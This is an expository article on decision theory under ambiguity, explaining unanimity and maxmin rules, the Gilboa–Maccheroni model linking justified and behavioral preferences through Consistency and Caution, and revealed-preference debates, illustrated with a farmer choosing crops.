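# Combining an Incomplete Justified Preference with a Complete Behavioral Preference

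## Acts, sets of priors, and preferences with gaps

Decision theory studies how people choose, or ought to choose, among options with uncertain results. Its basic object is a preference, which ranks options two at a time. A preference is complete if it ranks every pair and incomplete if it leaves some pairs unranked. Economists usually assume completeness, reasoning that people eventually have to choose and so will always display some ranking. But people sometimes have to choose without being able to justify their choice. A doctor may be unable to show that surgery is better than medication for a particular patient and still have to recommend something.

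*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) describes such a person with two preferences. The justified preference ("objectively rational" in the paper) contains only the rankings the person could defend to others, so it may be incomplete. The behavioral preference ("subjectively rational") contains the choices the person will make, so it is complete. The model joins two theories from the 1980s, both of which replace a single probability with a set of probabilities. Preferences with gaps have since appeared in work on artificial agents, where some researchers hope to use them to make an agent accept being shut down.

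### States, acts and mixtures

A farmer must decide in spring what to do with a field, without knowing whether the summer will be dry or wet. Dry and wet are the two states of the world, and exactly one will occur. An act is an option that has an outcome in each state. Planting sorghum, which does well in a dry summer, is an act, and so is planting rice, which needs a wet one. Leasing the field to a neighbour at a fixed rent is a constant act, because the farmer gets the same outcome in either state.

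Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the farmer, on a scale where a lottery with known odds is worth the average utility of its prizes, weighted by those odds. With utilities in hand, a pair of numbers describes each act, the dry-summer result first:

- f = (10, 0), planting sorghum
- g = (0, 10), planting rice
- k = (4, 4), leasing the field
- f+ = (11, 1), planting sorghum with a subsidy worth 1 in either weather

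A prior is a probability distribution over the states. Here one number fixes it, the probability p of a dry summer. The expected utility of an act under a prior is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

EU_p(f) = Σ_s p(s) · u(f(s))

This is 10p for sorghum, 10(1 − p) for rice, 4 for the lease whatever p is, and 1 + 10p for subsidised sorghum. A farmer who was sure that p = 0.5 would value them at 5, 5, 4 and 6.

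Acts can also be mixed. In each state, the mixture αf + (1 − α)h gives f's outcome with probability α and h's outcome with probability 1 − α. An equal mixture of sorghum and rice yields (5, 5), because a fair coin decides between 10 and 0 in a dry summer and between 0 and 10 in a wet one, and the average is 5 in both. The mixture is a hedge that combines two uncertain acts into a constant one. Planting half the field with each crop would have a similar effect.

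Write f ≿ g for "f is at least as good as g". If f ≿ g holds and g ≿ f does not, the preference is strict, written f ≻ g. If both hold, the person is indifferent, written f ~ g. The standard theory places three main requirements on ≿:

- Completeness: for all f and g, either f ≿ g or g ≿ f (or both).
- Transitivity: if f ≿ g and g ≿ h, then f ≿ h.
- Independence: f ≿ g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h ≿ αg + (1 − α)h, for every act h and every α strictly between 0 and 1.

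The usual argument for independence is that the coin toss should not change the farmer's preference between f and g. If the coin lands tails, she gets h whatever she picked. Her pick matters only if the coin lands heads, and then she faces the plain choice between f and g. Anyone who satisfies all three requirements, plus some milder ones about continuity and about preferring acts that are better in every state, ranks acts by expected utility under a single prior.

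### Why one prior may be too few

That last result is strong because it turns every uncertainty, however vague, into definite odds. Daniel Ellsberg argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that many sensible people do not behave this way and do not wish to.

His simplest case has two urns of 100 balls each. One contains exactly 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and likewise for black. No prior fits these choices, because red and black from the unknown urn would each need a probability below one half, and the two probabilities would then add up to less than one.

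A second case uses only one urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Red has probability 1/3. If black has probability λ, yellow has probability 2/3 − λ. The preference for red over black requires λ < 1/3. The bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 and the bet on "red or yellow" with probability 1 − λ, so the other preference requires λ > 1/3.

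The answers Ellsberg gathered were weak evidence of how common the pattern is, because he collected them under what he called nonexperimental conditions. However, an almost identical experiment by John Chipman supported his findings. Some people Ellsberg asked kept to the axioms, and a minority showed the opposite pattern, favouring the unknown urn. The cases are persuasive because a number of people who knew the axioms well, and had felt committed to them, thought the conflict over and decided to keep their choices. They included Leonard Savage, who had formulated the axioms.

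Ellsberg argued that the available information rules out some distributions but does not single one out. In the three-colour urn, the person can exclude any distribution that does not give red a probability of 1/3, but every λ from 0 to 2/3 remains reasonable. A natural next step is to include all the remaining distributions in the model. The prior set, C, is the set of priors that the decision maker regards as admissible. Theorists take it to be closed, so that it includes its own endpoints, and convex, so that it includes every weighted average of its members. Adding these endpoints and averages changes no ranking under either of the rules described below.

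For the farmer, suppose that the forecasts she takes seriously put the chance of a dry summer anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and that she has no good ground for favouring one of them. Each act now has a range of expected utilities:

| Act | Dry | Wet | Expected utility | Range over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 10 | 0 | 10p | 3 to 7 |
| g | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10p | 3 to 7 |
| k | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| f+ | 11 | 1 | 1 + 10p | 4 to 8 |

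The table does not yet settle how to choose. For that the farmer needs a rule for getting from many priors to a ranking.

### The unanimity rule, and what a gap is

Bewley (1986), in a working paper that reached a journal only in 2002, kept independence and gave up completeness. In his theory one act is better than another only when every prior in the set agrees. The version with weak preference, which Gilboa and colleagues use, is the unanimity rule:

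f ≿ g if and only if EU_p(f) ≥ EU_p(g) for every p in C

Because expected utility is linear in p, we only need to check the endpoints, p = 0.3 and p = 0.7. Subsidised sorghum's expected utility is exactly 1 higher than plain sorghum's at both, so f+ ≻ f. Their ranges of expected utility overlap, but this doesn't matter because the rule compares the acts one prior at a time. Subsidised sorghum is also preferred to the lease, k, because the two tie at 4 when p = 0.3 and f+ is ahead everywhere else. Bewley's original formulation starts from strict preference and requires a strictly higher expected utility under every prior, so the tie at 0.3 would leave f+ and k unranked.

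At p = 0.3, sorghum is worth 3 and rice is worth 7, and at p = 0.7 the values swap. Neither act is at least as good as the other under every prior, so neither f ≿ g nor g ≿ f holds, and the pair is a gap. Sorghum and the lease form another gap, since sorghum is worth 3 at p = 0.3 and 7 at p = 0.7, while the lease is always worth 4.

A gap differs from indifference, although in both cases the farmer prefers neither sorghum (f) nor rice (g) to the other. A slight improvement to one option shows the difference. Suppose a subsidy adds 1 to the value of sorghum, and call the subsidised crop f+. If the farmer were indifferent, as she would be if she were sure that p = 0.5 and valued both crops at 5, she would prefer subsidised sorghum to rice, because f+ ≻ f and f ~ g together imply f+ ≻ g. With the whole range of priors, she still prefers neither, because subsidised sorghum is worth 4 and rice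 7 at p = 0.3, while at p = 0.7 they are worth 8 and 3. The pair f+ and g is therefore also a gap, even though f+ is better than f.

The subsidy would have to reach 4 before sorghum was at least as good as rice under every prior. The more the priors disagree, the more one option can improve while the two remain incomparable. If the farmer could narrow the range to 0.45 to 0.55, a subsidy of 1 would be just enough. Restating Bewley's theorem in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018) note that if a preference of this kind is complete, the set contains only one prior and the standard theory applies.

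The unanimity rule still satisfies independence, because mixing both f and g with the same act h multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by α under every prior, which leaves its sign unchanged. The rule also satisfies transitivity. If f is at least as good as g and g is at least as good as h under every prior, then f is at least as good as h under every prior.

The unanimity rule does not determine what the farmer should plant. It also fails to rank Ellsberg's bets, although most people have a firm preference between them. With a prize worth 1, a bet on the known urn has an expected utility of 0.5, while a bet on the unknown urn has an expected utility anywhere from 0 to 1. Bewley addressed such gaps with an inertia assumption, under which a person has a status quo and leaves it only for something she prefers. A farmer who already leases out her field would keep leasing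 it rather than plant sorghum, and a farmer who already grows sorghum would turn down the lease. This assumption yields a choice, but the choice depends on the starting point, and some decisions have no obvious starting point.

### The maxmin rule, and the price of always having an answer

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, made the opposite trade. They kept completeness and weakened independence. Their maxmin rule gives each act a single score, its lowest expected utility over the prior set, and ranks acts by that score:

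f ≿ g if and only if min EU_p(f) ≥ min EU_p(g), with each minimum taken over all p in C

Any two numbers can be compared, so there are no gaps. The farmer's scores are 3 for sorghum, 3 for rice, 4 for the lease and 4 for subsidised sorghum. She is indifferent between the two crops, would rather lease than plant either without a subsidy, and is indifferent between leasing and subsidised sorghum. Here the subsidy does break the tie between the crops, since subsidised sorghum (f+) scores 4 and rice (g) scores 3.

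The rule also produces Ellsberg's pattern. In the three-colour urn, again with a prize worth 1, the bet on red scores 1/3 and the bet on black scores 0, because there may be no black balls. The bet on "black or yellow" scores 2/3 and the bet on "red or yellow" scores 1/3. This result depends on taking the minimum over expected utilities rather than payoffs. A person who looked only at the worst payoff would see $0 in all four bets and have no reason to prefer any of them, which is why Ellsberg rejected that older kind of worst-case rule as an explanation.

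The farmer's ranking violates independence when she mixes acts. She ranks the lease above sorghum because its lowest expected utility is 4 and sorghum's is 3. If she mixes each half and half with rice, the lease becomes (2, 7), whose lowest expected utility is 3.5, at p = 0.7, and sorghum becomes (5, 5), which is worth 5 for certain. She now ranks the sorghum mixture higher, but independence requires the ranking to stay the same. It reverses because sorghum and rice have their worst cases at opposite ends of the prior set, so mixing them offsets both, whereas the lease has the same utility in both states and gains no such benefit from rice.

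Gilboa and Schmeidler think the fault lies with the axiom, not the farmer, because the full axiom does not account for hedging. They keep a weaker version, certainty-independence, in which the added act h must be constant. Mixing in a constant act provides no hedge, because it moves the scores of both options by the same amount. Mixing sorghum and rice each half and half with the lease gives (7, 2) and (2, 7), which both score 3.5, so they remain tied. Gilboa and Schmeidler also add uncertainty aversion, which requires that when a person is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of the two is at least as good as either. Their theorem, published in 1989, shows that these axioms, together with completeness, transitivity, continuity and the preference for acts that are better in every state, hold exactly when the maxmin rule describes the person's choices for some prior set and some utility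 function. Unless the person is indifferent among all acts, the choices determine that prior set uniquely. It need not match any set that an outsider would draw up from the evidence.

The same farmer, with the same forecasts, has a gap between sorghum and rice under the unanimity rule and a tie between them under the maxmin rule. Gilboa and colleagues use almost the same pair of acts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), for a person who knows nothing about the odds and has no argument for ranking one act above the other. Forced to decide, she might treat them as equivalent because the case is symmetrical. If someone then improved one act slightly, she could choose between them easily, but she would still have no argument that her choice was right.

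## The model that pairs a unanimity preference with a maxmin preference

If she had to choose, the farmer might well take subsidised sorghum over rice, but she could not show anyone that she was right. Gilboa and colleagues build their model on this distinction. They call a choice objectively rational if the person can convince others that she is right to make it, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that she is wrong. Planting sorghum with the subsidy rather than without it is rational in both senses. Planting rice rather than unsubsidised sorghum is only subjectively rational, because neither the farmer nor an adviser who disagreed with her could convince the other.

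Gilboa and colleagues concede in a footnote that "intersubjective" would be more precise than "objective", because they make no reference to an external truth. In a 2008 draft of the paper, they add that who counts as a reasonable person to convince remains a personal judgment.

They compare being able to convince someone with having a proof. A proof may start from scientific facts, statistical analysis and anything else that people accept as objective, and use logic, mathematics and the axioms of decision theory as rules of inference. The justified preference consists of all rankings that someone could prove in this way, so each ranking has its own justification. The behavioral preference must be free of contradictions, a test that applies to all its rankings together. For example, a farmer could reasonably prefer rice to sorghum, sorghum to the lease, or the lease to rice, but having all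 three preferences is contradictory because they form a cycle, even though no one could say which of them is the mistake.

The draft draws two analogies, one from statistics and one from law. A classical statistician rejects a hypothesis only on evidence that any reasonable person would accept, and therefore often can reject neither the hypothesis nor its negation. A Bayesian statistician always has a probability to report, but other people need not share it. Criminal courts convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt and otherwise return the default verdict of "not guilty". Civil courts treat the two parties more evenly and have no obvious default, so they must find for one side, sometimes on weaker grounds.

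The draft calls a way of behaving irrational for someone if it embarrasses her, meaning that she wants to change it once an adviser has explained it to her. People whose choices change with the wording of a question usually want to change, but chess players who miss the best move do not, because they cannot work out the best strategy however often someone calls them irrational. Oddly, a person who cannot follow the explanation never feels embarrassed, and so counts as rational. Gilboa and colleagues accept this because they want judgments of rationality to show where advice could help, not to reward intelligence.

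### The axioms and the reasons for them

An axiom suits the justified preference if it is a sound rule of inference, and it suits the behavioral preference if people would be embarrassed to break it. Some axioms pass both tests and some pass only one.

| Axiom | Justified preference | Behavioral preference |
|---|---|---|
| Basic conditions | yes | yes |
| Completeness | for constant acts only | for all acts |
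| Independence | when mixing in any act | when mixing in constant acts only |

There are four basic conditions:

- Preorder: every act is at least as good as itself, and the ranking is transitive.
- Monotonicity: if f's outcome is at least as good as g's in every state, then f ≿ g.
- Continuity: if a mixture of f and g is at least as good as h for a series of weights, it is still at least as good at the limit of the series, and likewise if h is at least as good as the mixture.
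- Non-triviality: the person strictly prefers some act to some other act.

Transitivity is justified differently for the two preferences. For the justified preference, a proof that f is at least as good as g and a proof that g is at least as good as h combine into a proof that f is at least as good as h. Behavioral rankings may have no proofs, so the draft defends their transitivity with a dialogue. A decision maker protests that her earlier choices were arbitrary and that nobody should build a theory on them. Her consultant replies that she did make them, and tells her to imagine the headlines if she now refuses f because h is available.

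Monotonicity is easier to defend. The model takes the person's utilities as given, so showing that f does at least as well as g in every state is about the simplest possible proof that f is at least as good as g. Continuity is mostly a technical convenience, and no finite number of choices could refute it. Non-triviality excludes a person who is indifferent among all acts, because any set of priors would fit her equally well.

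The farmer's behavioral preference is complete because she will eventually do something. Her justified preference is complete only for constant acts, which means she knows how she values every outcome and every lottery with known odds. Any gap in her justified preference therefore comes from not knowing the probabilities of the states.

The most interesting difference concerns independence. Take again the person who knows nothing about the odds and treats a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) as equivalent by symmetry. Now mix each of them half and half with a:

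- ½a + ½a = (1, 0), which is just a again
- ½b + ½a = (½, ½), which is constant

Independence would also require her to be indifferent between these two. But mixing has removed all the uncertainty from b and none from a, so she may well prefer the constant act. When the consultant in the draft reminds her that she called a and b equivalent, she answers that she never knew they were equivalent, that it was a default decision, and that she does not want him to draw further conclusions from it.

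She could not give that answer about a justified ranking. If she has a proof that f is at least as good as g, she can extend it with the usual argument for independence to prove that a mixture of f with any act h is at least as good as the same mixture of g with h. So the justified preference satisfies independence in full.

The behavioral preference need satisfy independence only for mixtures with constant acts, which is the certainty-independence axiom of the 1989 theorem. Mixing in a constant act hedges neither option, so it gives a person no reason to reverse her ranking.

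Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that some people will find full independence reasonable even for behavior, and that others will find the constant-act version too strong for either preference. They call this an empirical question and offer their axioms as suggestions.

### Two preferences with nothing yet to connect them

The notation f ≿_J g means that f is justifiably at least as good as g, and f ≿_B g means that f is at least as good as g in behavior. Theorem 1 concerns only the justified preference, which satisfies the basic conditions, completeness for constant acts and independence exactly when the unanimity rule describes it for some prior set C_J and utility function. The prior set is unique, and the utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The result resembles Bewley's but allows infinitely many states.

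Theorem 2 is the 1989 theorem about the maxmin rule, applied to the behavioral preference alone. It yields a prior set C_B and its own utility function. The consultant in the draft defends one of the theorem's axioms, uncertainty aversion, by arguing that someone who refuses to reduce her dependence on unknown probabilities seems to like uncertainty, which is fine for a gambler but looks bad in a public figure.

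Nothing so far connects C_J with C_B. A farmer could defend her rankings using probabilities of a dry summer between 0.3 and 0.7, then act as if the probability were between 0.8 and 0.9. Two further axioms rule this out.

### Consistency

Consistency: if f ≿_J g, then f ≿_B g.

This axiom follows from the definitions, because one way to convince a person that she is wrong to prefer g to f is to show her a proof that f is at least as good. Gilboa and colleagues regard the axiom as fundamental, perhaps as part of what the two preferences mean. If a person's provable rankings did not carry over to her behavior, it would be unclear whether both preferences belonged to the same decision maker.

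Consistency implies that the two utility functions are equivalent and that C_B is contained in C_J. Suppose instead that the farmer's justified set runs from 0.3 to 0.7 but she acts on a set that runs from 0.2 to 0.7. She can prove that sorghum is at least as good as a constant act worth 3, because sorghum is worth at least 3 under every prior in the justified set. But when she acts, she values sorghum at 2, its value when p = 0.2, so she would choose the constant act despite this proof. A similar conflict arises whenever C_B contains a prior outside C_J, because some act then has a lower minimum expected utility over C_B than over C_J.

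If C_B lies inside C_J, the two preferences cannot conflict, because an act that is at least as good as another under every prior in C_J is also at least as good under every prior in C_B, and so has at least as high a minimum expected utility there. Consistency therefore allows the farmer to act on the range 0.4 to 0.6, or on the single prior 0.5. It rules out beliefs that she cannot reconcile with the evidence, but it does not determine how much the evidence's vagueness should affect her choices.

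### Caution

Caution: if k is a constant act and f ≿_J k does not hold, then k ≿_B f.

When a person compares an uncertain act with a constant one, she first looks for a proof that the uncertain act is at least as good. If she finds one, Consistency requires her to weakly prefer the uncertain act. Otherwise, she takes the constant act.

The farmer has a gap between sorghum (f) and the lease (k), and Caution resolves it in favour of the lease. The axiom gives only a weak ranking, but a strict one follows. Sorghum is worth only 3 at p = 0.3, so she cannot prove that it is at least as good as a constant act worth 3.5. By Caution, her behavioral preference then ranks that constant act at least as high as sorghum. She strictly prefers the lease, which is worth 4 for certain, to the constant act, so she also strictly prefers it to sorghum.

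She justifiably prefers subsidised sorghum (f+) to the lease, but she is indifferent between them in her behavioral preference. She can't prove that subsidised sorghum is at least as good as a constant act worth 4.1, 4.01 or 4.001. By Caution, each of these constant acts is therefore behaviorally at least as good as subsidised sorghum, and by continuity so is the lease, which is worth 4.

The draft defends the weak form of Consistency that permits this tie, even though subsidised sorghum is worth more than the lease under every prior except 0.3. It argues that proving subsidised sorghum at least as good as the lease, without being able to prove the reverse, does not prove it strictly better, because the true chance of a dry summer may be exactly 0.3. That is a fair point about proofs, but it is less persuasive as advice to a farmer, who might reasonably want to break the tie in favour of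 the crop.

Caution also differs from the other axioms in its logical form, as the draft acknowledges. Transitivity derives a new proof from two existing ones, whereas Caution applies when there is no proof, so a person can use it only after she and her advisers have derived everything they can. Similarly, a court reaches a verdict of "not guilty" when a proof is missing.

### How Caution makes the two sets equal

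Suppose again that the farmer's justified set runs from 0.3 to 0.7, and that she acts on the range 0.4 to 0.6. This satisfies Consistency. She scores sorghum at 4, its value when p = 0.4, and so prefers it to a constant act worth 3.5. But sorghum is worth only 3 when p = 0.3, so she has no proof that it is at least as good as the constant act, and her preference violates Caution. The same problem arises for any behavioral set smaller than the justified one, so the two sets must be equal.

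This is the content of Theorem 3, the main result of the paper. The following are equivalent:

- The justified preference satisfies the basic conditions, completeness for constant acts and independence. The behavioral preference satisfies the basic conditions, completeness and independence for constant mixtures. Together they satisfy Consistency and Caution.
- There are a single prior set C and a single utility function such that the unanimity rule over C describes the justified preference and the maxmin rule over C describes the behavioral one.

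The set is again unique, and so is the utility function, apart from its zero and unit.

Uncertainty aversion is missing from the list of axioms in Theorem 3. It is no longer an assumption, because Caution supplies it. Without it, the other behavioral axioms still give every act a score on the utility scale and yield a set C_B such that the score is never below the act's minimum over C_B. Gilboa and colleagues take this step from earlier work by Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci. The rest is a chain of inequalities:

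min over C_B ≤ score of f ≤ min over C_J ≤ min over C_B

The middle inequality follows from Caution. If the score exceeded the minimum over C_J, some constant act would have a value between the two, and the person would prefer f to that constant act without a proof, which Caution rules out. The right-hand inequality follows from Consistency, since a minimum over a larger set cannot be higher. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal and the score is the minimum.

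The maxmin rule comes mostly from Caution. Cerreia-Vioglio (2016), in *Objective rationality and uncertainty averse preferences*, weakened the independence axiom for behavior further, so that it applies only when all three acts are constant. The axiom then places no restriction on how the person mixes uncertain acts, but the maxmin rule still follows. Giving up independence for constant mixtures while keeping Caution is therefore not enough to avoid the maxmin rule.

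### Default to Certainty and the proof of Theorem 4

Theorem 4 reaches the same conclusion from a shorter list of behavioral axioms and a slightly stronger version of Caution.

Default to Certainty: if k is a constant act and f ≿_J k does not hold, then k ≻_B f.

The only change is that the person now strictly prefers the constant act. Caution and Consistency conclude only with weak rankings, so someone who is indifferent among all acts satisfies both. Theorem 3 needs non-triviality to exclude her, but Default to Certainty already does so because she never strictly prefers anything.

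With this axiom, the behavioral preference needs only to be complete, transitive and continuous. The proof derives monotonicity, non-triviality and independence for constant mixtures, so they no longer have to be assumed. Sorghum, worth 10 in a dry summer and 0 in a wet one, can serve as the example.

1. The two preferences agree on constant acts. If one constant act is justifiably at least as good as another, Consistency carries the ranking over to behavior. If it is justifiably strictly better, then the other is not justifiably at least as good, and Default to Certainty makes the behavioral ranking strict too. So the farmer's behavior follows the same utility scale as her arguments.

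2. The behavioral preference is monotone. Suppose f's outcome is at least as good as g's in every state. By step 1, she can justify each of these comparisons between outcomes. Monotonicity of the justified preference then gives f ≿_J g, and Consistency gives f ≿_B g.

3. Every act has a constant equivalent. By monotonicity, a constant act worth 10 is at least as good as sorghum, and sorghum is at least as good as a constant act worth 0. Move gradually from 0 to 10 by mixing these two constant acts. Completeness means that each mixture is at least as good as sorghum, or at most as good, or both. By continuity there can be no jump from one to the other, so at some value r she is indifferent between sorghum and a constant act worth r.

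4. The value r cannot be above the minimum. Suppose r were 3.5. At p = 0.3 sorghum is worth 3, so she has no proof that sorghum is at least as good as 3.5 for certain. By Default to Certainty she would strictly prefer the constant act, which contradicts her indifference.

5. The value r cannot be below the minimum. Suppose r were 2.5. Sorghum is worth at least 3 under every prior, so it is justifiably at least as good as a constant act worth 3, and Consistency carries this ranking over to behavior. She also prefers 3 for certain to 2.5 for certain. By transitivity she would strictly prefer sorghum to the constant act worth 2.5, which again contradicts her indifference.

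So r = 3, the lowest expected utility of sorghum over C. The same argument applies to any act, so every act is equivalent in behavior to a constant act worth its lowest expected utility over C. The person ranks any two acts by ranking their constant equivalents, which is the maxmin rule.

An axiom about constant acts can determine the choice between two uncertain acts that the justified preference does not rank. Neither Caution nor Default to Certainty applies directly to sorghum and rice, because both are uncertain. But each crop is equivalent to 3 for certain, so by transitivity the farmer is indifferent between them. Subsidised sorghum is equivalent to 4 for certain, so she chooses it over rice, although her justified preference still does not rank the two.

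Steps 4 and 5 also show what each of the two linking axioms does. Consistency alone allows the farmer to value sorghum anywhere from 3 to 7, the range of its expected utility over her priors. Caution then selects the lowest value, 3. As Cerreia-Vioglio puts it, Caution allows only the completion that gives each act its lowest possible evaluation.

Caution has a similar effect when the justified preference does not follow the unanimity rule. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) applies Caution to a justified relation that compares acts through simple bounds on their value. The person then values each act at its simple lower bound, which is the most ambiguity-averse way to complete that relation.

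In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) use Consistency and Caution to connect what they call a mental preference with a behavioral one. Their decision maker has several scientific models and worries that none of them is correct. They make the behavioral preference complete because of the "burden of choice", as in the 2010 paper.

### Is the maxmin rule too extreme?

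Gilboa and colleagues call Caution much more demanding than Consistency and note that many people have found it unreasonable to judge an act by its worst expected utility. A case in the draft shows how demanding the axiom can be. Suppose there is no information, so C contains every distribution over the states. An uncertain act is worth 1 in every state except one, where it is worth −ε for some small ε, and the alternative is a constant act worth 0.

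The uncertain act has an expected utility of 1 − q(1 + ε), where q is the probability of the bad state. With ε = 0.01, this is negative only if q is above about 0.99. Even then the person's expected loss is at most 0.01, whereas under other priors her expected gain can be as high as 1. Caution still requires her to take the constant act, because she cannot rule out that the bad state is nearly certain.

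The farmer's case is milder. Sorghum beats the lease whenever p is above 0.4, which is three quarters of the range from 0.3 to 0.7, and she leases anyway. She has no grounds for treating the priors in the range as equally likely, so this fraction doesn't show that most of the evidence favours sorghum. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, describes the structure of the rule as extreme in a different respect. It gives every prior in the set the same standing and excludes every prior outside it, so a forecast of 0.30 can decide the farmer's choice while a forecast of 0.29 has no effect.

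A standard defence of the maxmin rule is that the prior set in the 1989 theorem comes from the person's choices and need not match the evidence. If she behaves less cautiously than the evidence would suggest, her set is smaller than the set of distributions compatible with the evidence. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues observe that the 1989 axioms have no formal link to any underlying probabilistic information, so the axioms do not restrict how she forms her set from that information.

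This defence is weaker for the 2010 model because the same set C has to describe both the arguments the person can give and her choices. If C_J contains every prior that she considers possible, then Caution makes her act on the worst of them, and she can't explain this away by saying that the set only summarizes her behavior. The maxmin rule looks extreme here because pairing the two preferences fixes a set of reasonable priors independently of her choices.

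The simplest remedy is to drop Caution and keep Consistency. The justified preference then keeps its set C_J, and the person applies the maxmin rule to some smaller set inside it. For the farmer, whose justified set runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the choice of behavioral set has these effects:

| Behavioral set | Score of sorghum | Score of the lease | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 3 | 4 | lease |
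| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 | 4 | either |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 4.5 | 4 | sorghum |
| 0.5 only | 5 | 4 | sorghum |

All four sets satisfy Consistency, but only the full range satisfies Caution. Some completions replace Caution with a weaker axiom and use rules other than maxmin.

In the last row of the table, the behavioral preference satisfies independence in full. Its set of priors then shrinks to one prior from C_J, and the farmer maximises expected utility as in the standard theory. As the draft notes, every way of combining full independence with Consistency amounts to choosing such a prior. The two preferences still differ, because she can defend only the rankings on which all priors in C_J agree.

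With a prior of 0.39 she leases the field, and with a prior of 0.41 she plants sorghum, but nothing she knows supports one over the other. In *Rationality of Belief*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) argue that people often have too little information to arrive at a single prior, and that rationality does not require one.

Much the same complaint applies to a smaller range, since she would have to choose its endpoints. Caution avoids this problem because, once she has settled on C_J, she needs no further judgment about which priors to act on. That seems a real advantage for someone who must explain a policy to the public, though it hardly makes up for the result in the example with ε.

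It also leaves open how the farmer should choose C_J. Gilboa and colleagues note that what counts as hard evidence is also subjective, like the choice of a significance level. She could decide that forecasts below 0.4 are too poorly supported to take seriously. Her set would then run from 0.4 to 0.7, sorghum would score 4, and she would no longer prefer the lease.

She would get this result without giving up Caution, but the smaller set would also change her justified preference. That preference did not rank sorghum and the lease before, but now sorghum would be worth at least as much under every prior she admits. She would be claiming that she can prove this ranking, so she would have to be able to explain to her neighbour why the chance of a dry summer could not be 0.35.

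## Whether a gap means anything once every choice is made

The maxmin rule settles every choice the farmer could face, so an economist may ask why she still needs a justified preference. The objection goes like this:

- Preference is what choice reveals. Preferring rice to sorghum just means choosing rice when both are available.
- Someone who must act always chooses, since leaving the field empty is a choice too. Her preferences are therefore complete.
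- A gap that makes no difference to her choices is idle, and a theory can do without it.

According to Mandler (2025), in the *Introduction* to *Economics without Preferences*, economists have a well-rehearsed answer to anyone who says that people cannot rank some options. Economists make people choose between the options and declare that the choices reveal their preferences.

### What a single choice reveals

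In Bernheim's precise version of the first premise, x is strictly revealed preferred to y if the person chooses x, and not y, when offered the two. This reading assumes that choices satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, which roughly requires that if x is acceptable in one choice where y is available, x is also acceptable in any other choice where both are available and y is acceptable.

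The premise causes problems even for people whose preferences have no gaps. An indifferent person also has to choose something, and an observer will record a strict preference that she does not have. Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, calls this indifferent selection and gives an example of the harm it can do. One person strictly prefers a to b, and another is indifferent but happens to take b. A planner who reads both choices as preferences sees a conflict of interest, and may keep b although a would help one person and hurt nobody.

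Danan distinguishes a person's behavioral preference, which is what she would select if she had to choose, from her cognitive preference, which is which options she likes at least as much as others. He links the two by a compatibility condition under which, if she likes *a* strictly more than *b*, she also strictly prefers *a* to *b* in behavior. If she likes them equally, she may select either.

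Compatibility resembles Consistency, but it carries over strict rankings instead of weak ones. The farmer's maxmin preference ties subsidised sorghum with the lease. This tie satisfies Consistency, but it would violate compatibility if her justified preference replaced Danan's cognitive one.

Danan develops Savage's suggestion for detecting indifferent selection, which is to add a small bonus to the option the person did not choose. Suppose a shopper chooses 3 kg of apples and 1 kg of pears over 1 kg of apples and 3 kg of pears. If adding any amount of either fruit to the second basket, however small, changes the choice, the shopper was indifferent between the original baskets. A shopper who strictly preferred the first basket would still choose it when the bonus was small enough.

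Danan proves a general version. If the cognitive preference is complete and continuous, and every option has a slightly better one nearby, then a person's choices determine her cognitive preference uniquely, and indifferent selection appears as a sudden jump in her choices. The assumptions are essential. Without the requirement that a slightly better option is always nearby, the shopper's choices would also fit indifference among all baskets, combined with a habit of taking the larger total and then more apples.

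Even standard theory needs more than one choice to identify a preference, and the same kind of evidence can point to a gap. If the farmer sometimes plants sorghum and sometimes rice, and continues to vary when either crop alone carries a subsidy of 1, neither indifference nor a fixed strict preference explains what she does. Seeing her refuse the subsidy once is not enough, because someone who strictly preferred rice might also refuse a subsidy on sorghum. Danan's theorem cannot identify the gap either, because he assumes that both preferences are complete in order to make indifferent selection the only way they can differ.

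Choices from larger menus can also reveal a gap. Offered only sorghum and rice, a farmer with a gap between them might take either. If subsidised sorghum is added, she might take that or rice, but never plain sorghum. This violates the weak axiom, because plain sorghum and rice were both acceptable before and, of the two, only rice still is. A farmer who was indifferent between the two would take the subsidised sorghum. *Indifference or indecisiveness?* builds a theory of choice on a weaker axiom and shows that an observer can then tell indecisiveness from indifference from choices alone.

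### Choosing every time without a complete ranking

The farmer chooses a crop every spring, but this does not show that she has a complete and transitive ranking, because her choice between two crops may depend on which one she already grows. Gilboa and colleagues credit Mandler (2005) with distinguishing psychological preferences, which may be incomplete, from revealed preferences, which are complete but may be intransitive.

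Bewley's inertia assumption shows how this can happen. Under this status quo rule, the farmer will make these choices:

- If she grows sorghum and can switch to rice, she keeps sorghum.
- If she grows rice and can switch to subsidised sorghum, she keeps rice.
- If she grows sorghum and can have the subsidy as well, she takes it.

An observer who reads each choice as a preference will conclude that she prefers sorghum to rice, rice to subsidised sorghum, and subsidised sorghum to sorghum. These preferences form a cycle, but it has not made her worse off, because she has accepted only trades that were improvements.

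Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, uses this kind of behavior to argue against the claim that rationality requires completeness and transitivity. Preferences can be incomplete if they are a person's judgments about her own welfare, and sequences of them can be intransitive if they are her choices. In both cases, the status quo rule protects her from harm.

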